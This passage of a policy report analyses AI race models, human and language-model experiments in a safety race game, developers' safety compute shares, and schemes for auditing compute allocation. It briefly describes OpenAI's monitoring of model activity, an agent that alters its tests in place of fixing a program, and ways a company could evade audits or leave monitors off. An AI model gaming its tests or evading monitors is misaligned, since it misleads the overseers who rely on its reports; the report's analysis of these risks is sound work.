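Their historical cases show both effects. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up its own force, then found in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. The public launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, also in 1957, showed the Americans that they had a close rival, and they hurried to launch their own four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race.

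These cases are weak evidence. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one for each combination of secrecy and distance, and other differences between the cases could explain the outcomes. Most of the evidence is also about how fast states built weapons, not how carefully. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. His remark is more relevant because it concerns how a mistaken belief about a rival led someone to support a dangerous project.

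### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in what competitors can do with what they learn about each other. Teams in the 2013 model and in the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues choose their precautions once, so they can use information to decide how cautious to be, but not to reward restraint or punish a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, capability is the result of past speed, so a firm that sees a rival's capability can tell whether the rival has held back and respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that where agreements are possible, information can sometimes make states better off by letting them condition their strategies on each other's behaviour.

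Restraint also depends on the prize. The winner takes everything in the 2013 model, whereas profits in Fudenberg and Koh's models change gradually with the gap between rivals, and there is no finishing line. A close rival even helps restraint in their models, because the leader gives up less by waiting for the rival.

Both results could apply to the same companies at different times. While capabilities advance gradually and developers can react to each other, seeing more of what rivals are doing helps them hold back. If a lead of a few weeks in the last months of a takeoff decided the outcome, news that a rival was close could set off the sprint that Armstrong and colleagues describe. None of these models combines repeated choices with a decisive final stage, so they cannot show which effect would be stronger.

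Developers might reduce this conflict by disclosing what they do rather than how capable their models are. An outside evaluator could confirm that a company had kept to an agreed pace or safety share without publishing its latest test results. A rival that knows the company's pace and starting point can still estimate how capable its models are. But the rival only needs to know whether the company kept to the agreement to decide whether to do the same.

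## Race games played by people and by language models

The race models so far assume that players work out their best choice. Real decision-makers may not, so two studies in 2026 observed how a race game is actually played, one with people and the other with language models. Both used a game developed from an older theoretical model.

### A race of many rounds

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race with many rounds, and *To regulate or not* develops it further. In each round, a player moves safely or unsafely. A safe move costs a little and advances the player one step. An unsafe move costs nothing and advances the player *s* steps (for example, 1.5) but increases the risk of a setback that wipes out the player's earnings. The players share some income in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

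The model follows a population of players who tend to copy whoever earns more. Some always play safe, some always play unsafe, and conditional players start safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

Suppose the finish is so close that only the prize matters, and that the whole prize is worth 1 per round to a player that moves safely. Two safe players share it and get 1/2 each. Two unsafe players finish *s* times as fast and get *s*/2 each, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of a setback. Both are therefore better off safe if

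*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

An unsafe player that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, which is worth (1 − *p*)*s*, and leaves its rival with nothing. The population moves towards safety if safe play earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This requires 1/2 > (1 − *p*)(*s* + *s*/2), or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, unsafe play earns more for everyone, and above 78 percent players become safe without outside pressure. Between the two, players end up unsafe although all would earn more if all were safe, so regulation helps in this range. The payoffs imply that the part of the range above 67 percent is a stag hunt, because a player facing a safe rival earns more there by also being safe.

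Copying the rival offers no protection when the finish is close, because a conditional player that meets an unsafe one falls half a step behind in the first round, never catches up and loses the prize. When the finish is far away, falling behind in one round matters little, and the prospect of retaliation keeps most players working safely even if outsiders rarely detect unsafe work. Han and colleagues infer that advertising artificial general intelligence as imminent could itself weaken precautions.

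A distant finish can also lead players to be safer than is good for them. In the model's main example, two safe players earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each if nobody monitors them. Two unsafe players therefore do better than two safe ones when the risk of a setback is below 50 percent, but the population may still settle on safety. This comparison counts only the players' earnings, not the harm a setback might do to others.

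Players race against their joint interest over a wider range of conditions when there are more than two teams, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

### People in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a short version of this game. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and 340 finished. Each participant ran a company that raced against another participant's. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending, so players didn't know which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds.

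As in the theoretical model, a safe move advanced a company one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. If both companies moved safely in a round, each earned 1 point, and if both moved unsafely, each earned 2. If their moves differed, the unsafe company earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split them.

The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of its moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser kept its earnings however unsafe its moves had been.

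The table gives the expected points for players who make the same move in every round, calculated from the payoffs.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. The games in the other two rows are stag hunts. But participants could change their move every round, which gave them a better option than always playing safe or always playing unsafe. One unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead of a rival that always plays safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, that player wins the 100 points and faces a setback risk of only 6.7 percent.

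Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main prediction that people would play safe more often when the risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. From the second round on, however, participants in both groups chose unsafe moves 56 percent of the time. When players readily copy success, the evolutionary model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at 60 percent risk and almost none at 90 percent, so it greatly overestimated how sharply people would respond to the risk.

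The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing these results. Its participants chose unsafe moves 64 percent of the time, a small to moderate difference. But 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In regressions that control for nationality and other traits, the differences between risk groups are no longer statistically significant.

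### Reacting to the rival and falling behind

After their registered predictions had failed, the researchers used regressions to look for what else predicted an unsafe move, so the results are exploratory. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant played unsafe. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a probability of 45 percent to 66 percent. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered statistical model, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the odds were only 1.3 to 1.8 times as high, depending on the participant's own last move. Some pairs may contain two people who both like unsafe moves, which can look like they are reacting to each other. But the pair baseline also absorbs reactions that have built up over several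 rounds, so the true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. On average, participants who were behind chose unsafe moves more often than those who were ahead. In the fullest regression, each further step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but only after rounds in which both players had been safe, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). After a participant's own unsafe move, each step behind lowered the odds by an estimated 15 to 20 percent. A simpler regression showed no clear relation between position and unsafe play.

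Being ahead may still affect participants' choices, even if these numbers don't show it. Participants who like unsafe moves get ahead by making them, so many of the leaders are people who already favoured such moves. An experiment could separate the effect of leading from this prior preference by giving some players a head start at random.

The odds of later unsafe moves were about 1.3 times as high for participants who opened with an unsafe move as for those who opened with a safe one, although this difference weakened when the regression also included the recent history of the race. Before the race, each participant had chosen one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to make unsafe moves. One small gamble is a crude measure of someone's attitude to risk, but the result fits with earlier experiments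 on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Together, these factors explain only a small part of what participants did. People varied a great deal for reasons the study did not measure.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played against copies of itself, producing 60 records of play per model, which the researchers compared with the records of 340 human participants. They also fitted a separate prediction program to each group to find out which facts about the race best predicted the next move.

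| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
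| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its choices depended little on the rival's last move, which influenced people's choices more than anything else. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. This is much closer to the evolutionary model's sharp switch than people's play was. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the risk level.

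People also differed more from each other than the copies of any one model did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar records of play into eleven patterns. People produced all eleven, but Claude Opus 5 produced only two. A race simulated with copies of one model would therefore leave out most of the variety found among human players.

Instructions changed the models' behaviour far more than personal attitudes changed people's. Pham and colleagues prompted some models to play an executive with a set willingness to take risks. Raising that willingness from the lowest of six levels to the highest increased the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a developer let agents decide how to divide its research compute, the agents' instructions might therefore matter more than the choice of model.

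It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The human participants had to pass a comprehension test before playing. Pham and colleagues report a test of only one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It correctly recalled the rules 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also depended on the cover story. It never played unsafe in a story about a technology race, but did so up to a third of the time in other stories with the same rules.

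### More than two players

Only two models, both made by OpenAI, played in the races with three to five companies. Across 180 races, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither pattern supports the prediction that more rivals always mean less safety, but neither is evidence against it, because the researchers did not run a matching two-player condition and adding companies also changed the payoffs. When everyone plays safe, each company earns a third of a point per round in a three-company race but loses 0.2 points in a five-company race.

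With no instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described a very risk-tolerant executive, the order reversed, with 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for the company in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reflects a selection problem also found in the human data, since a company that plays unsafe more often is more likely to be in front. GPT-5.4-nano played much the same in every position.

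### Laggards in the game and leaders in the models

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead makes both teams safer. In the human experiment, leaders also became safer as their lead grew, at least after rounds in which both players had been safe, but laggards became less safe. These laggards behaved more like the hostile laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which gambles to catch up, or the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which always races.

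However, the regression does not show which side was responding to the gap, because one player's lead is the other's deficit and the analysis fits a single line through both. The same result would appear if only the leaders reacted, relaxing as they pulled away, or if only the trailing players did.

The experiment's rules also give participants who are behind a reason to play unsafe that an AI developer would not have. Only the winner can suffer a setback, so a participant who expects to lose earns more in every round by playing unsafe and risks nothing. In a race where a catastrophe harms everyone, a developer in last place would still have something to lose by adding to the danger. Han and colleagues' theoretical work finds that sharing the setback among the players doesn't change the thresholds for a close finish, but the experiment did not test this with people.

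The main claim of the race models is that competition reduces safety. The experiment cannot measure this effect because every participant had a rival, and there was no comparison group that developed the same technology alone. In Gan's terms, the game includes the contest for a prize but leaves out the hazard externality, since no participant's unsafe move endangers anyone else.

Companies also decide differently from a person choosing between two buttons for a £2 prize. They have boards, regulators, customers and employees who may object to cutting safety, and they can reduce the share of labour they give to safety by a few percentage points instead of abandoning it. These differences could make a company less likely to cut safety than the participants were, but a board worried about losing to a rival could also push for cuts.

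People in the race games responded to what their rival had just done. This finding is the most likely to carry over to AI companies, because many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma have found the same thing. But participants saw their rival's move after every round, whereas an AI company's rivals may not notice a cut in its safety share for months.

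## How developers divide their compute now, and how a share can be checked

If developers published their safety shares and outsiders checked them, rivals would notice a cut sooner. Anthropic published its share in September 2026. OpenAI has released figures that look similar but measure other things.

### Anthropic's 6 and 12 percent

From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12 percent. Mint reports both figures from Anthropic's own measurements. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of the safety work. Alignment research tries to make models behave as people intend, interpretability research studies what happens inside them, and evaluations test what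 they can do and how they behave.

Both figures are shares of research compute, so the first can be compared with the 9 percent in Gan's calibration. If Anthropic put half of its compute into capability research, as Gan's racing developers do, about 3 percent of all its compute would go to safety.

Retellings of a compute figure can easily omit the total it is a percentage of. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports for Bloomberg that 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". Readers could take this to mean a share of all the company's compute, used to monitor models rather than to do research on them.

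The 12 percent comes closer to a safety share of automated research labour. If the research that AI systems drove is part of the total, as the reports suggest, the two figures also limit how large a part it was. Let *a* be the fraction of research compute that AI systems drove. The safety share of the remaining research compute is then

(6 − 12*a*)/(1 − *a*) percent.

The safety share of the remaining compute cannot be negative, so *a* was at most about one half. That share was 4.5 percent if *a* was 20 percent, and 2 percent if *a* was 40 percent.

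Safety made up a larger share of the compute that AI systems drove than of the rest. This may not reflect a decision to assign agents to safety. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models. Those training runs probably make up much of the compute that agents did not drive, and they lower its safety share whatever the agents are doing.

For the same reason, safety's share of compute can understate its share of labour. Suppose a safety agent and its experiments use a quarter as much compute as a capabilities agent and its experiments. A developer that gives safety 6 percent of its research compute then has about 20 percent of its agents working on safety.

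One week is also a short sample. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute and uses 40 for one large training run and 6 for safety research. If the run ends and the developer uses those 40 units to serve customers for a week, safety's share of research compute rises from 6 to 10 percent without any increase in safety research. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which would show how much the share changes from week to week. It also plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor the measurements.

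### What OpenAI's figures measure

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it monitors (inference means running a trained model). The percentage varies a lot with the kind of work. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this does not mean OpenAI devotes 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment.

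In this system, detectors that use little compute examine a model's internal activity piece by piece and pass anything suspicious to AI agents that investigate it. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and in evaluations where the model can use tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all inference. Monitoring adds about 2 percent to OpenAI's total compute if the covered inference takes 10 percent of that total, and 6 percent if it takes 30 percent.

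Monitoring also differs from research in how long its benefits last. Research findings make later models safer too, while a monitor mostly reduces danger while it is running, though researchers can learn from what it catches. A developer could double its monitoring compute without better understanding why its models misbehave, so a single share that combines monitoring and research would be hard to interpret.

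The restrictions on Astra in August show why a disclosure has to cover all of a developer's compute. A report on Astra-class models alone would have shown a cut of more than half, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that the total allocation across the workloads OpenAI analysed barely changed. Most of the compute taken from Astra-class models went to the other models. OpenAI's percentages imply that these already had almost three times as much compute, so the total fell by only about 2 percent.

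OpenAI also reports that it moved safety work "deeper into the model lifecycle" and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This could be a real increase in safety effort, but it makes a safety share harder to calculate. Tests done during a training run use the same chips as the training, so the developer has to decide which chip hours to count as safety.

Some evidence suggests that competition shifts compute within OpenAI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cites ten current and former employees who said that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. In December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT after Google released a model that did better on independent benchmarks. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits,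 and several people close to the company said that those who did not work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still received "the majority of our compute and investment". He did not separate safety from other research, and the employees' complaints were about experimental work in general. The episode resembles what the race models assume, since compute shifted towards the competitive product after a rival's success, but it does not show that safety research lost compute.

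### What a share of 6 percent can show

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of total compute for the other large developers, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). The estimates cover compute used for research and inference, including on rented chips, but do not show how much goes to safety. They could still help readers judge how much compute a published safety share represents. If one developer has three times the research compute of another, it gets twice as much safety compute from a 4 percent share as the other gets from 6 percent.

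Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies aren't required to disclose the vast majority of the information they want about automated AI research. Companies therefore release it voluntarily and in a limited way, or not at all. A developer that gives safety a small share of its compute has little reason to publish the figure, so published shares may be higher than is typical.

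We can't tell from Anthropic's 6 percent alone whether the company gives safety too little. In the illustrative formula for splitting a research budget, two equal developers in a race with a decisiveness of 4 would each choose 6 percent if *a*, the exponent on safety, were 0.19 and *b* were 1, though they would jointly prefer 16 percent. But if *a* were 0.064 and *b* were still 1, each would choose 6 percent even without a race.

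Comparing figures from before and after an agreement on pacing would be more informative than another week of the same measurements, because it could show how far competition had been holding the safety share down. The share of research compute could still mislead, since it also rises when capability research shrinks, as it does under Gan's common rule. A useful comparison would therefore also need the amount of safety compute, in chip-hours.

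### Why safety work is hard to define

Some research improves both safety and capabilities. Xataka describes an agent that is asked to make a program pass its tests and alters the tests instead of fixing the program. A training method that stopped such cheating would make the agent easier to trust and a better programmer. Evaluations can also serve both purposes, because developers can use the failures a test reveals to decide what to train next.

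Product safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests from customers, make a product safer, but they are part of running it and don't necessarily teach researchers anything about the next model.

An example in Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a proposal that the AI Futures Project also published on its blog, shows how much these choices matter. In its hypothetical split of a developer's compute, 64 percent goes to capability research, 4 percent to other research, 4 percent to classifiers that check for misuse, and 19 percent to serving customers, while 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent also serves customers, but Dean and Larsen count it towards capabilities because the developer trains on the results.

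The table shows the safety shares this developer could report. The second and third rows count the classifiers as research compute. The third also assumes, for illustration, that a tenth of the capability research improves safety as well.

| What the developer counts as safety work | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Other research | 4% | 6% |
| Other research and misuse classifiers | 8% | 11% |
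| Both, plus the capability research that also improves safety | 14% | 20% |

A developer could therefore report any share from 4 to 20 percent without misreporting how it used any chip. The 6 percent in the first row matches Anthropic's figure, but the two figures cover different categories. Dean and Larsen's "other research" includes any research with minimal effects on capabilities, whether or not it has anything to do with safety.

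They define capability compute broadly, as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the same work also helps safety. It includes compute used to run experiments that improve algorithms and data, produce and filter training data, train more capable models, and use AI internally for any of these. They concede that a precise definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as companies cannot greatly advance capabilities with compute that falls outside the definition.

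Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of capability work under which limiting the compute for it would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabel or adjust their work to avoid the limit. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet these requirements, but Westover and Sheffield propose a narrower definition, partly so that companies can use the rest of their compute to improve safety. They also want outsiders to keep access to the models, since this spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

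They accept that the boundary is fuzzy, and they think wrongly counting harmless work as capability research does less damage than missing real capability research. This is sensible for a rule meant to slow progress, but it measures safety effort poorly. The method that stops agents from altering their tests would count entirely as capability research, so under a limit on such research it would compete for compute with projects that do nothing for safety.

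They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. If Anthropic is right that safety research usually needs less compute, some valuable safety research will be too small to affect such a count. A developer could halve that research without visibly changing its published figures.

### Logging and classifying every job

Dean and Larsen's scheme, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, begins with a database of everything that runs on the company's chips, measured in GPU-hours (an hour of work by one AI chip). The company sorts the jobs into research, inference for customers, inference for its own staff, and monitoring. Each entry records who started the job, when, and on what type of chip. For research jobs, the company also keeps the code and datasets. For inference, it records the model and the amount of text, and keeps transcripts unless it has agreed not to retain the data.

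Research entries also have to record which agent started a job and which further jobs and agents that job started. This matters more as automation advances. An auditor can ask a person about an experiment they launched, but when one agent has launched hundreds of others, the auditor needs a trail from each experiment back to the original assignment.

In the second step, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. Otherwise, differences in chip speed would distort the shares. If safety research uses 10 chip-hours on old chips and capability research uses 90 on new chips that are four times as fast, safety has 10 percent of the chip-hours but only 2.7 percent of the computing work.

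The company then uses both AI systems and people to decide which jobs count as capability research. It also estimates how much compute is idle, for instance because chips are spares, have broken down or are not yet in use.

### What the public would see

Dean and Larsen suggest a public report, perhaps every two weeks, that gives the estimated compute split, the ratios for converting between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also explain how the company and its auditor arrived at the numbers.

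Reporting this often would help rivals notice a change sooner. Two weeks is well within the 5-month limit in the illustrative version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, at a hazard of 6 percent a year. If rivals believed it, a compute report could also warn them earlier than the firms in that model are warned, because it would show a shift of compute before the resulting AI model existed.

To make the classification easier to check, the report would also describe perhaps 30 non-capability projects, which the company would draw at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 10 percent of the compute in this category was really capability research, the chance that the sample included at least one misclassified project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. If only 2 percent was, the chance would be 45 percent for one report but more than 99 percent over half a year of reports with fresh samples.

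Sampling projects works well for detecting large shifts. In Dean and Larsen's example, a developer that moved just 4 of its 64 points of capability research into "other research" would double the size of that category, and about half of the projects sampled from it would be misfiled. But readers can catch a misfiled project only if they can recognise it as capability research from its description. A project that advances capabilities but also fits the category it is filed under could appear in every report without anyone objecting.

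Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that punishes misreporting. They would start with the safety frameworks that large developers publish under SB 53, a Californian law, and later move to financial disclosures or to regulation with real penalties. They expect companies to do a good deal of internal checking as a result, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they were not signing something false. Fist, Khan and colleagues are more cautious about legal requirements. They want companies to voluntarily share information about their progress in automating research, and would legally require public disclosure only about risk management. A safety share could arguably count as either kind of information.

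### What an auditor could establish

An outside auditor would then verify the report. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides this into two tasks. Auditors have to confirm that the compute they can see is split as the company claims, and that the company is not using compute they cannot see. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for pacing depends on the second task, including rules that never mention compute. For example, a company required to monitor its agents could leave the monitors off on chips the auditors didn't know about. Outside estimates of total compute, such as Epoch AI's, might help with this task, because a company that reported far less than the estimate would have to explain the difference.

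Dean and Larsen note that a report could still be wrong because executives lie or staff mislead their own leadership. Numbers can also become inaccurate without deliberate deception, as people begin to work towards the figure instead of what it is supposed to measure. They worry most about this where a company relies on outside compute and where it decides what counts as capability research, so they propose that reports state explicitly that the company is not misusing either.

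They consider the baseline version of their method "not sufficiently robust" for verifying a slowdown, because companies under a real limit would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that additional audit measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even under that pressure. The 6 percent figure is an estimate for a proposed scheme, not the result of a trial audit. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which also suggests a 15 percent cap on capability compute, Larsen and Dean write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

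An error of that size would matter much more for a safety share than for a limit on capability research. Suppose auditors in Dean and Larsen's example mistook 4 percentage points of compute spent on capability research for other research. Capability research would really use 68 percent of all compute instead of 64, about 6 percent more than reported. But the category for other research would contain only this mislabelled work, so the true safety share could be zero.

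Hidden compute has the opposite effect. If the developer secretly ran capability research equal to 6 percent of its reported compute, other research would fall only from 5.9 to 5.4 percent of research compute. But capability research would be 9 percent larger than reported, which would matter a great deal to a rival even though the safety share had hardly changed.

A developer that wants credit for its safety research can open those projects to auditors, who then need to examine only a few percent of its compute in detail. Showing that a certain amount of safety research took place is easier than showing that no capability research took place anywhere else. It doesn't establish that the safety research was any good, since a developer could raise its share by running large safety experiments that taught it nothing and still log them accurately.

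## What one developer's commitment achieves

A developer can limit its own capability research without an auditor, an agreement or a law. Anthropic did so in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. How much safer such a step makes the race depends on what rivals do in the meantime and on whether the company keeps its commitment when they catch up.

### One developer slows and two race on

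Gan models a race among three developers in which one commits to spending a smaller share of its compute on capability research and the other two choose their best replies. If the first developer cuts its share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the level all three would choose jointly, its rivals cut theirs only to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule holding all three to 0.06 percent would lower it to 6 percent, so one developer acting alone achieves 27 percent of that reduction.

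The table also gives two milder cuts. The last column, derived from Gan's payoff formula, compares the restrained developer's expected payoff with what it would get by racing.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Research share of its rivals | Risk with one developer restrained | Risk if all keep to that share | Change in the restrained developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | −21% |
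| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | −4% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | −2% |

Most of the fall in risk in the first row comes from the restrained developer's own research, which now adds almost no hazard. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent. But the two rivals account for two thirds of the original hazard, and one developer's restraint hardly reduces that part.

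The developer that slows to 0.06 percent almost never wins the prize and loses about a fifth of its expected payoff. Each rival's payoff more than doubles because the race is safer and has one fewer serious contestant. Under the common rule, all three would get more than three times what they get from racing.

A cut to 10 percent offers a much better trade-off. The developer finishes about ten months later but loses only about 2 percent of its payoff, because the lower risk offsets most of the harm from its worse odds of winning. The risk to everyone falls by 7 percentage points. The model may overstate the developer's loss, since it leaves out any gain from serving customers with the freed compute. But if a lead of a few weeks decided who won, the same cut would be ruinous for the developer.

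### When rivals slow down and when they speed up

If one of Gan's three evenly matched developers falls far behind, the other two each win the prize about half the time instead of a third of the time. A month's head start then shifts their chances more, because the contest between them is nearly even. But each also expects a larger payoff, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe.

In the baseline, the larger stake matters slightly more. By Gan's equations, a month's head start is worth 2.5 percent of a developer's payoff with three developers racing and about 2.3 percent with two. The value of a month barely changes between research shares of 35 and 50 percent, so this small difference is enough to move the rivals from one share to the other.

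Rivals can also respond by speeding up. For a small cut by one of *N* level developers, Gan finds that the others slow down if

prize / value of one business > *N*(*N* − 2),

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. With two developers the right side is 0, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, exactly the ratio in Gan's baseline, so a very small cut leaves the rivals where they were. With four it is 8. If the prize is still worth three businesses, the other three developers then have more reason to hurry, because each one's chance of winning rises from a quarter towards a third, where speed is worth most to it. (In the calibration itself, four developers are already at the 95 percent limit and cannot go any faster.)

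In Gan's model, rivals react only to the change in their own odds and stakes. If firms can also respond to one developer's restraint by holding back themselves, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, that developer could achieve more than 27 percent of the joint gain. This would happen only if rivals already think racing is dangerous enough that they would rather stop together than race alone.

### What became of earlier promises

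In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. Jan Leike, one of those leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's budget had never come near 20 percent.

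The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a fixed block of chips that starts at 20 percent of the total falls to 5 percent after one year and 1.25 percent after two. Outsiders could not check any of this at the time, because OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had or how much the team received.

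A promise of 20 percent of all compute every year would have achieved much more. In Gan's model, a developer that raises its safety share from 5 to 20 percent of all compute accumulates safety knowledge 1.5 times as fast. If one of the three developers did this by diverting compute from its customers, and kept its capability research at 50 percent, his figures imply that the risk would fall from 75 to about 69 percent.

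Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

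A commitment to pause only with a significant lead is close to the leader's rule in the 2013 race model, where the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. The rule is reasonable for one company but works badly if all of them adopt it. When several developers are level, none has a significant lead, so none pauses, including those that would have paused if the others had.

OpenAI's safety framework has a similar condition. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours (2026) points out that since 2025 the framework has allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

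A conditional promise can help sustain restraint, as the grim trigger does in RAND's repeated game, if the rival fears the consequences of abandoning restraint. A careless developer probably would not fear this one, because OpenAI's weaker safeguards would increase the danger for everyone and the careless developer would bear only part of it. The clause also ties OpenAI's precautions to those of the least careful company in the field. Its last limit is the valuable one, because it keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the rival's. If two companies each promised to stay more protective than the other, neither could undercut the other.

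### Six weeks, fourteen days and a hundred people

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 is the most concrete step a developer has taken on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph from the essay by Anthropic's chief executive, which says the company moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January because it decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security first. The paragraph stresses that no incident prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

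*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. During those two weeks, the newest and least understood agents are kept out of the automated research labour that builds their successors.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved staff. Dozens of technical staff had already left its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams for alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were following. With about 30,000 agents at work in the company, a hundred people matter mostly because of the agents and compute they take with them. Part of the effort goes into preventing theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained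 model. That protects Anthropic's lead and keeps the model from people who might misuse it, but doesn't make the model behave better.

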